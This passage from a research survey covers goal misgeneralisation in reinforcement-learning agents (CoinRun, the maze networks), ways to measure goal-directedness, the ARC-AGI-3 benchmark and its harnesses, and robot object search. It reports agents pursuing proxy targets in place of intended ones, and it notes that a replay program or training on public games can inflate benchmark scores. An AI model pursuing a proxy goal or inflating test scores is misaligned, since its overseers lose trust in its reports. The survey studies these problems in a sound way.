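When the reward doesn't distinguish between two targets, the learning method and the agent's earlier training determine which one it pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this on a much larger scale than the original experiments. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve trained on a single target, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one target and then on a second. Each test maze held two objects drawn from 24 combinations of shape and colour, and each agent tried all 276 possible pairs 100 times.

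The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for each object using three-quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right about 90% of the time. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents in these 108 cases had never had to choose between objects.

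Brown and Young found that shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, though some shapes had more influence than others. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the agent followed colour instead, but that result came from a single pair of objects. These findings don't support a simple rule that agents prefer one feature over the other.

Agents trained on one object and then on another also still valued features of the first, even features that played no part in the second stage. If the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the second target's new features. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would tend to value red highly, and would value rings much less than if the first target had been a different colour. Reversing the order of the stages could change the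 result significantly.

Brown and Young chose sequential training partly because developers train language models in several stages. They cite recent studies in which such models behaved unexpectedly after further training. Their agents are small networks in a deliberately simple setting, so the experiments don't show whether early targets persist in the same way in a language model.

### Changing one feature at a time

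The most direct way to find out what an agent has learned is to separate features that always occurred together. Moving the coin showed that CoinRun's agent wasn't heading for it, but the agent could still have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and continued to the right.

The training method has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, and in 950 images the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to it. So the actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's target from the critic's estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

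This method can only rule out features that the experimenters think to separate. The flask robot might pass a test with white trays and still depend on the height of the shelf, which nobody varied.

### Looking inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had always been within a 5-by-5-square region at the top right. They tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It went to the cheese in about 71% of them, so "it learned to go to the corner" describes it poorly. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the choice point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese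 was close by.

Mini and colleagues then looked at the network's activity partway through its calculation. At that stage the network has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. In 11 channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To check that the network used this information, the researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the choice point in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

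Mini and colleagues could also redirect the mouse to some parts of the maze, but not all, by changing one number out of 32,768. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they had not found. Inspecting a network can therefore reveal one representation of the target and miss others. The 11% figure also shows that the channels they found carry some information besides the cheese's position. They also had the advantage of knowing what to look for.

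### Measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number for how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a candidate goal, expressed as a score for each outcome.
2. For each average score an agent could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Select the one of these policies that best predicts the agent's actions, and measure how much better it predicts them than pure chance does.

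Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predicting policy also does so 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss, the figure is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the difference between the two, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

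A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also get 0.69, because the measure registers how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that a change of sign would fix this. A more serious limit here is that the measure gives the same result for any two goals that have the same scores in every outcome. On CoinRun's original levels, it couldn't distinguish pursuing the coin from pursuing the right-hand end. The maximum also rises with the number of decisions, so agents in environments of different sizes are hard to compare. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) add that the most rigorous definitions are difficult to compute in real settings, and propose a simpler one based on whether a policy is close to the best for many simple rewards.

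*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how far a language model uses its abilities when a task requires it to combine them. Most of the models it tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed in this sense. A low result doesn't show whether the model was pursuing another goal or making little effort. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) both tests a model in altered environments and examines its internal representations, which could help to distinguish these explanations.

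### Training on the levels with most regret

More varied training works if designers know what to vary, but Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed throughout training without anybody noticing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method for finding the missing variety automatically. A second program, the adversary, selects training levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score.

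A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the adversary selects levels with the cheese elsewhere, even if they are too rare to have much effect on an average score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average score is within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels.

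All the regret-based methods taught the mouse to seek the cheese when the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels, a share at which standard training failed. The strongest version also edited levels to make new ones and calculated the exact best score for each. It worked in all three games at every share above zero tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Designers usually can't calculate the best possible score. When the same version had to estimate it from the highest score reached so far, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance on levels with few chests, so it was difficult to tell how much the agent was losing there. The method also needs a correct reward on the rare levels, which designers may not have thought about, as with the lava in inverse reward design. If no available level separates the target from the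 proxy, the method can succeed only if its edits create one.

### Asking which target is meant

Armstrong and colleagues kept two hypotheses about the reward and asked a person to choose between them. Their agent first explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared observations from these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at one picture for each candidate and picked the coin. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on its own estimate of that reward.

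| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent that maximises the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent told which candidate is correct | 71.70% |

The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practised on levels with moved coins, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the person's answer. The algorithm is proprietary and its developers ran the test. Asking a person helps only if one of the candidate goals is right, and the same limit applies to the robots that defer to people when uncertain about their objective.

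Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, in place of a person. They paused the maze agent's training and gave the model some of the agent's paths. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the training mazes didn't distinguish the cheese from its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had the model compare pairs of paths, and trained a reward estimate on the 1,800 comparisons. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this estimate as its reward.

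Nait El Barj and Sautory repeated this for ten sizes of the region that held the training cheese. For seven sizes, the agent did better in the test than one trained on the ordinary reward, and for the other three it did about as well. It gained nothing when the cheese was always in the same square, because the agent then returned to mazes where the cheese and the corner could not be told apart. The model correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself.

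### Whether "wrong goal" is the right description

One could describe most of these failures without mentioning goals. An image classifier that labels a picture "flask" whenever it contains a white tray has learned a shortcut, but few people would say it has a goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that goal misgeneralisation resembles shortcut learning, but the shortcut here is in the reward the agent appears to pursue, not just in its rule for choosing actions.

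CoinRun alone gives this reply only modest support, since a program that only moves right collects nearly as many coins as the trained agent. The mazes give it more support because the route to the corner is different in each one. The mouse can't get there with a fixed list of moves, so it has to be skilled at finding its way, even though the corner is the wrong place to go.

Another objection is that the agent may be unable to recognise its target once it has moved, which would make its failure one of capability. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if brief further training or a suitable prompt would make it do the task well. The maze network that Mini and colleagues examined meets this standard easily, since it tracked the cheese and often went to it with no further training. The evidence is weaker in CoinRun, where Armstrong and colleagues' agent began to go back for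 coins after extra training equal to 0.05% of the original steps, but was far from reliable.

The boundary between pursuing the wrong target and lacking the capability to reach the right one can also be unclear in agents that propose their own targets and then plan how to reach them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that judging a proposed target includes judging whether the agent can reach it, which is a matter of capability. Judging this better reduces both kinds of failure.

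Even so, the distinction helps predict how much harm a failure will do. When Shah and colleagues' agent followed the wrong partner from sphere to sphere, it lost points steadily, whereas an agent that stood still or wandered at random would usually have ended with a score of 0 or 1.

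## Experiments: games that state no goal

In the CoinRun experiments, researchers had to work out which target a trained agent had learned. In another kind of experiment, the designers know the goal, and an agent new to the game has to infer it during play. Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests and competitions that compare machine and human reasoning.

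### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game lets the player use some combination of five keys, an undo command and clicks on cells, and it waits for the player between turns. The screen never shows words or numbers, and the designers avoided conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

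A language model receives each screen as text. Its prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise explains only how to reply. Nothing tells the model what counts as winning, and the only direct evidence comes when a level ends.

The Foundation published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models, and reserves the last 55 for a competition. It tried each game on about ten members of the public and included the game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt.

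The Foundation therefore describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean that a typical person solves them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the public games, and people finished the whole game in 145 (42%) of them. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, compared with two of the 14 who tried bp35.

### How the scoring works

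The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number needed by people who are also playing for the first time. For each level, h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. The agent's level score is (h/a)², capped at 1.15, where a is the number of actions it takes. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human median scores 0.25. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number.

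Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 actions for each. An agent clears three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | not cleared | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | not cleared | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.6875 and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 11.25%. A second cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels the agent cleared, which is 6/15, or 40%, here. The agent loses most of that 40% because it was slow on levels 2 and 3.

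The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 132.25%. The paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give the maximum as 115%, so the limit should come after squaring. If the agent had cleared level 1 in 8 actions, the game score would be 12.25% under the text and 13.4% under the formula.

Only actions in the game count toward the score, so an agent can reason or run code for any length of time between moves. But to save money, the Foundation stops a run once the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

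### What early models got wrong

At the launch, the best model scored 0.50%. A few weeks later the Foundation examined 160 recorded games played by two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game and describes three common failures.

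In the most frequent failure, the model observed something correctly but never worked out how the game worked. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had noticed that one key rotated the container and another applied paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the pattern, and it scored zero. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished it.

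The models also mistook new games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 interpreted cd82 as a game about falling sand or flooding an area with colour, and another game, ls20, as Breakout. The models kept choosing moves based on the known games' rules, although a resemblance to a known game can suggest a useful first guess.

Sometimes a model cleared a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, and its score implies that the median person took about 28. Its hypothesis that clicking teleported the active character was wrong, but the error didn't matter on that level. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, and Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to "fill" them until the run ended. The game is also hard for people. Five of the ten who tried it cleared at most one level.

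The ka59 failure resembles the one in CoinRun. The first level was consistent with both the true rule and the model's false one, so winning it did not show which was correct. The model should then have treated the second level as new evidence, but it kept its false rule.

When the models failed, Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, without committing to any. GPT-5.5's usual test runs did not include its reasoning, so the description of its behavior comes from separate runs in which it was asked to explain itself more fully. The Foundation used language models to find the failures, and people checked the results.

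### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Scores rose quickly over the following months. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects the Foundation's results up to September 2026. The table shows some of them, all from the semi-private games and all using the Foundation's own simple interface.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
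| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Not every new model did well. Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August, scored 2.1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a second result for GPT-6 Astra on the same games, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to a language model, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The Foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model, lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write, but the model loses any reasoning it didn't write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it becomes too long.

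Astra ran at six settings that control how much it reasons before replying. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

A low score with the Standard harness can therefore mean that a model failed to understand a game, or that it understood the game but failed to write down what it would need later. The Foundation keeps this harness for comparing models because it gives them all the same conditions, and it now reports both results. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The Foundation had expected models that could finish the games to still need many more actions than people to explore them.

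### Exploring without a theory of the game

An agent can win some of these games without any idea of the goal. In graph exploration, it treats each distinct screen as a point on a map and each action as an arrow to another screen. It records which actions it has tried from each screen and returns to screens with untried actions until a level happens to end. It doesn't need to know the goal because reaching it ends the level.

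The difficulty is the number of possibilities. With five keys, there are nearly 10 million different sequences of ten presses, and a single click can land on any of 4,096 cells. Recognising that different sequences lead to the same screen removes much of this work, but later levels still take a great many moves. The Foundation also tested its games against random play, and aimed to accept a level only if random play solved it at most once in 10,000 attempts. It made exceptions for some introductory levels, and random play wins the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts.

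In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, both leading entries relied on broad search. The winner trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, so that it could avoid actions with no effect. It scored 12.58%, and an entry that built a graph of screens came second with 6.71%. The competition used only three hidden games, so these results are not comparable with later ones.

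The scoring rule now discourages this approach by giving an agent that takes ten times as many actions as people only 1% of the credit for a level. Even without the penalty, a map of one level's screens would help little on the next level, where the layout is different. To do better there, the agent has to learn rules that hold on both levels.

### World models written as programs

Several groups have had language models write those rules down as computer programs. The theorems on world models concern information that an observer could extract from an agent's choices, whereas here the world model is a file that anyone can read and run. Schema, the system that Zeng and colleagues built, works in four steps:

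1. The language model writes a program that takes the current screen and an action and predicts the next screen.
2. The harness runs every recorded move through the program and lists the predictions that were wrong, so that the model can correct them.
3. The model chooses a target, such as finishing the level or reaching a spot where it can test a rule. A search inside the program looks for a sequence of actions that would get there, which uses no moves in the real game.
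4. The harness plays the sequence one move at a time and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the prediction.

In ls20, for example, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. The harness stopped, and the model added a rule for the object that had changed the key's colour. The model then checked the revised program against all the earlier moves.

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% in Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, a general tool that lets the model keep notes and run code. In Schema, it cleared every game using 57% of the total actions that people needed.

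They also removed parts of the system one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 and the ten public games that take people the most actions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| Rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No tools for checking the program against earlier moves | 62.3% |
| No tools for searching inside the program | 59.2% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

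Removing the stop after a wrong prediction caused the largest loss. In one level of ls20, the player has to refuel at stations that work only once. Without the stop, the model treated them as reusable and made 42 more moves after the first wrong prediction, until it ran out of energy. Checking the program against old moves prevents changes that fit the current level better but no longer reproduce earlier moves. In the game ar25, a version without these tools made such a change, and the share of all recorded moves that its program reproduced fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

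*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that is stricter than Schema. Schema lets the model decide when to check its program, while Twin blocks every move until the program reproduces all the recorded moves. With GPT-5.6 Sol as its language model, Twin cleared 179 of the 183 public levels and scored 93.3%.

A program can pass this check by storing every move it has seen, without having learned the game's rules. Skoutnev and colleagues therefore tested the finished programs on actions the agent had never tried from screens it had visited. The programs predicted the whole next screen correctly in 70.1% of cases. For the game wa30, the program reproduced 712 of 713 recorded moves but only 9.9% of the new ones. Twin still finished wa30, perhaps because it could correct the program as it played.

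### How Twin infers the goal

Even a program that predicts every move correctly is no use for planning until the agent has a goal. At the start of a game, Twin's goal test is a function that rejects every screen. Twin then proposes possible goals and tries them out.

The harness first searches inside the program for screens the agent could reach and checks them for signs of progress. It favours screens on which a colour has disappeared, a new colour has appeared, a small region has changed, or more than a quarter of the cells have changed at once. If it finds none of these, it takes the screen that differs most from the current one. When several screens show the same sign equally strongly, it picks the one reachable in the fewest moves. The language model then writes a rule describing what is special about the top candidate, such as "no grey cells remain".

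Before the agent uses any moves, the harness checks the rule against every screen recorded so far. When a player completes a level, the game replaces the winning screen before the agent sees it, so none of the recorded screens can be a winning one. A rule that any recorded screen satisfies must be wrong. If the rule survives, the agent plans the shortest route to the candidate screen and follows it. There are three possible results:

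- The level ends, which confirms the candidate.
- The agent reaches exactly the screen it predicted and nothing happens. Twin never proposes that screen again.
- The game departs from the prediction on the way. This says nothing about the goal, so Twin keeps the candidate, repairs the program and plans again.

Suppose a board has grey tiles around a central symbol, and clicking a tile changes its colour. The goal might be to make every tile red, or to make the tiles match the symbol. The agent makes every tile red in four clicks, but the level continues. This rules out "all tiles red" and every other rule that would have counted that screen as a win, such as "no grey tiles" or "at least three red tiles". The agent then tries to match the symbol. In the public game ft09, which works roughly this way, Twin's first candidate goal was correct.

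### Why a goal is harder to verify than a rule

Every move tests the program's account of the rules, but only a completed level shows the agent what a win looks like. In Twin's 25 games, the agent made 11,614 moves and completed 179 levels, or about one confirmed win for every 65 tests of the rules. A wrong prediction also shows which cells the program got wrong. When the agent reaches a screen it thought might be a win and the level doesn't end, it learns only that this screen isn't a win.

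Even after winning a level, an agent can't be sure what the goal was. If the level ends when the tiles match the symbol, and the matching tiles are all blue, the goal could be to match the symbol or to make the tiles blue. Only a level with a different symbol can show which, just as only moving the coin could show which of two possible targets the agent in CoinRun was pursuing.

Skoutnev and colleagues report that Twin's first proposed goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels it cleared, or 87%. But Twin keeps its program and notes from one level to the next, and 154 of these levels came after it had already won a level of the same game. The 87% therefore doesn't show how often Twin guesses the goal of an entirely new game. It would be the same even if all 23 misses were among the other 25 levels, the first Twin cleared in each game.

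Mistakes about the goal were less common than mistakes about the rules but used more moves. In the game sp80, Twin's program predicted 92% of moves correctly, yet the agent never found the goal of the sixth level. In sc25, a hidden countdown meant that each theory took many moves to test, and the agent used 647 of its 701 moves on the fourth level. It scored 32.7%, while the same language model, working by trial and error without Twin, scored 44.8%.

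### Memory and tools

Some of the rise in scores came from changes to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the Foundation's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A full screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could look back at no more than about 42 screens.

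OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The Decoder, a technology news site, compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first figure is for the public games and the second is for the harder semi-private ones. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, said that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". He considers this acceptable if companies report their settings and costs clearly.

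Results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the harness can matter when the model and the games stay the same:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| The Foundation's | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool | 57–62% |
| Twin | 93.3% |
| Schema | 92–97% |

The model's reasoning setting varied between these tests, so small differences in score mean little. Skoutnev and colleagues compare their 93.3%, a public-set score, with the 7.8% that the model scored on its own on the semi-private set. On the public set, the model alone scored 13.3%, so the gain is still 80 percentage points.

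Other systems have come close without requiring a world model. Prime Agent, a harness that the model can modify as it plays, scored 95.5% with Claude Opus 5, according to Skoutnev and colleagues. PRO-LONG gives a model a complete record of its moves and lets it search that record with code. It scored 94.6%, and some of its agents wrote world models without being told to. A complete record and the freedom to write code may therefore provide much of the benefit.

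A harness can also suit some games much better than others. Before the launch, the Foundation had researchers build harnesses based on three public games, then tested them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. Twin later cleared all nine levels of bp35, but its list of signs of progress still suits games played on coloured grids.

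### Better inference or more familiar games

The harness can't explain the whole rise. The best scores with the Foundation's simple interface went from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months, so the models themselves must have changed. They may have become better at inferring rules and goals in general, or had more practice on games like these.

The models could have trained on the public games, though the available dates don't show whether they did. According to Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's training data extend to May 2026 and GPT-6 Astra's to April 2026, after the public games came out. GPT-5.6 Sol's data stop in February, but the Foundation had already released three games in July 2025. The semi-private games are unpublished and use largely different mechanics, but a company could still generate many similar games and train on those.

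The Foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, which used puzzles where numbers stand for colours. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or say which colour each number stood for, but the model's reasoning matched them correctly.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check with a newer set of 70 games made of short strings of text. The player has to discover both the rules and what completes a level, and in many games can practise in a sandbox. In one game, activating a letter builds a bridge, but the bridge is too short to cross a triple barrier. A player who experiments in the sandbox can find that standing on a certain symbol makes the bridge three times as long.

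GPT-5.5 won about 26% of these games and Claude Opus 5 won 71%, most of them on a single attempt. The games first appeared in August 2026, after Opus 5's training data ended, so it can't have trained on them. This suggests that at least part of the improvement is general. Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train models on so many different environments that short games like these resemble something the models have already trained on. If so, it's hard to tell whether the improvement comes from training on similar games or from better inference.

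### Seeing the grid or finding the rules

Poor vision could also explain some of the early failures, since a model has to recognise shapes in a grid of 4,096 cells before it can infer anything. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games, cleared every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost the same.

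The text versions are not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout. Gemini's result on each game is also from its best run. The results show that Gemini could infer this kind of rule when the layout was simple, but not how much of the original difficulty came from vision.

The Foundation argues that vision is not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 solved the tr87 variant once it had a suitable harness. However, that harness let the model run code to analyse its past screens. The code may have done some of the visual processing, so this evidence doesn't settle the question either.

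In DiG-bench, where vision matters little, the main difficulty was finding the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70 games without help and 69 when the researchers told it the rules and the winning condition. They gave it both at once, so the test can't show which was harder to find.

DiG-bench also gives conflicting evidence about harnesses. Prime Agent, despite its high score on ARC-AGI-3, did no better on the 20 hardest games than Claude Opus 5 with a basic harness. But on the 21 public games, Zeng and colleagues found that Schema raised GPT-6 Astra's wins from 11 to 19 at a medium reasoning setting, and from 19 to 21 at the highest. The two tests used different models and mostly different games. A harness may help less when the model already reasons at length.

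Schema also worked in a much larger environment. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world with 256 rooms and 100 gems, where players have to discover how lifts, bridges and ice behave. After 20,673 actions, GPT-6 Astra had 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex. With Schema, it learned in one room that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-move route through a new ice maze, and every prediction was correct.

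### What a high score can show

A high score on the public games is weak evidence that an agent can explore. To demonstrate this, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying moves that people made, without exploring or inferring a goal. An agent whose developers have studied the public games can gain some of the same advantage less openly. For this reason, the Foundation keeps public results off its official leaderboard. Schema's 99.2% and Twin's 93.3% both come from the public games. Astra's 99.9% is better evidence because it comes from unpublished games.

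The score also counts moves but not the thinking behind them. Twin processed about 224,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per move and averaged 3.7 hours per game, whereas people who finished a game typically needed about eight minutes. Spending more time thinking to save moves would make sense for a robot that might break something with a wrong move, but not for one with 20 minutes of battery left.

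ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. Systems like Twin depend on these features. If the same action on the same screen could have different results, none of Twin's programs could reproduce every recorded move, and the agent would never be allowed to act. Skoutnev and colleagues suggest using programs that predict probabilities instead, but have not built them yet.

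The games also signal every win by ending the level, so Twin can confirm the right goal and eliminate wrong ones. If the flask robot picks up one of four red flasks in an office, nothing in the building changes to show whether it has the right one. It would have to ask somebody, and the answer would be reliable only if that person knew which flask the owner wanted.

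## Experiments: robots in unfamiliar rooms

In the standard object-search task, researchers put a robot in a home it has never seen and tell it to find, say, a chair. The robot has to decide for itself when it has found one.

### Searching a home for a chair

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, ran this task in six real homes. Their wheeled robot had a camera that measured colour and depth. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop. It was told to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed, and succeeded if it stopped within a metre of one before taking 200 steps or colliding too often. Any object of the right kind counted, so only the location was unknown, unlike in the search for one person's teddy bear.

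A run counts equally toward the success rate whether the robot goes straight to the target or wanders for an hour first, so researchers also report success weighted by path length (SPL). For each run, let S be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L the length of the shortest route to the target, and P the distance the robot travelled. The run's score is S × L/max(P, L), and the SPL is the average score over all runs.

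Suppose the shortest route is 6 metres in each of three runs. The robot succeeds after 8 metres in the first run and 18 metres in the second, and fails in the third. The runs score 0.75, 0.33 and 0, which average to an SPL of 0.36, although the success rate is 67%.

Gervet and colleagues compared three systems:

- The modular system draws a map of the home from above, with obstacles, explored ground and every object it recognises. A trained network takes this map and the name of the target and picks a place to explore. An ordinary route planner then works out the moves.
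- The classical system uses the same map and planner but always heads for the nearest unexplored area, whatever the target is.
- The end-to-end system is a single network that turns camera images and the name of the target directly into the next move. It has to learn from training how to remember where it has been and how to plan.

The modular system's network learned where couches tend to be by training on other homes. This knowledge serves roughly the same purpose as starting probabilities in search theory.

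### Results in six homes

Each system made ten runs in each home, which took 45 hours in all. The simulated test had 1,093 runs in 20 digitised homes.

| System | Success in simulation | Success in the six real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, version used in the homes | 48% | 23% |

The fall from 77% to 23% that Gervet and colleagues report for the end-to-end approach compares two different versions. They trained four versions and tried each ten times in one real home. The version that scored 77% in simulation never succeeded there. The version that scored 48% in simulation succeeded three times, so they chose it for the full test, where it scored 23%.

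The modular system led the classical one by six runs in 60, which could be due to chance, but the end-to-end system's deficit is far too large to explain that way.

The end-to-end system fell much further behind in the real homes because simulated images don't look like real ones. The modular system's exploration network used maps, and a map of a simulated living room looks much like a map of a real one, but the end-to-end network received unfamiliar images at every step. Gervet and colleagues tested an object recogniser trained on simulated images, and its accuracy score was 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. In the homes, the end-to-end robot often detected its target but failed to stop beside it, or kept returning to places it had already visited.

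The simulation also poorly predicted how the modular system would fail. More than half of its simulated failures came from misrecognised objects, which caused none of its six failures in the real homes. Five of the six came from depth-sensor errors, which the simulation does not model. Mirrors and televisions produced false depths, and noise near a doorway could make the map show a wall there, so that the robot ruled out the room behind it without searching it.

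Gervet and colleagues concluded that designers should keep the modules. Training on data from real homes would avoid the problem with images, but they considered this expensive, slow and potentially unsafe. Developers have since trained robots on such data, and end-to-end robots now carry out household tasks in homes they have not seen. The 23% is therefore best read as a result about networks trained on simulated images in 2022. The newer trials don't replace the search figures, though, because they mostly test how a robot handles objects in a room, not how it finds them in a whole home.

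### Moving the objects and the camera

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from almost invisible shifts in the objects' positions. A model can therefore score above 90% by memorising movements.

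Researchers altered the tasks and gave three models 50 attempts at each. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 98% to zero when the objects were in new places, and so did that of π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its successor, π0.5, averaged 38%. It succeeded at least 88% of the time on three of the tasks, including putting cream cheese in a bowl, but never on at least five others, including putting the bowl on a plate.

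*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing seven things one at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of the models, in per cent.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
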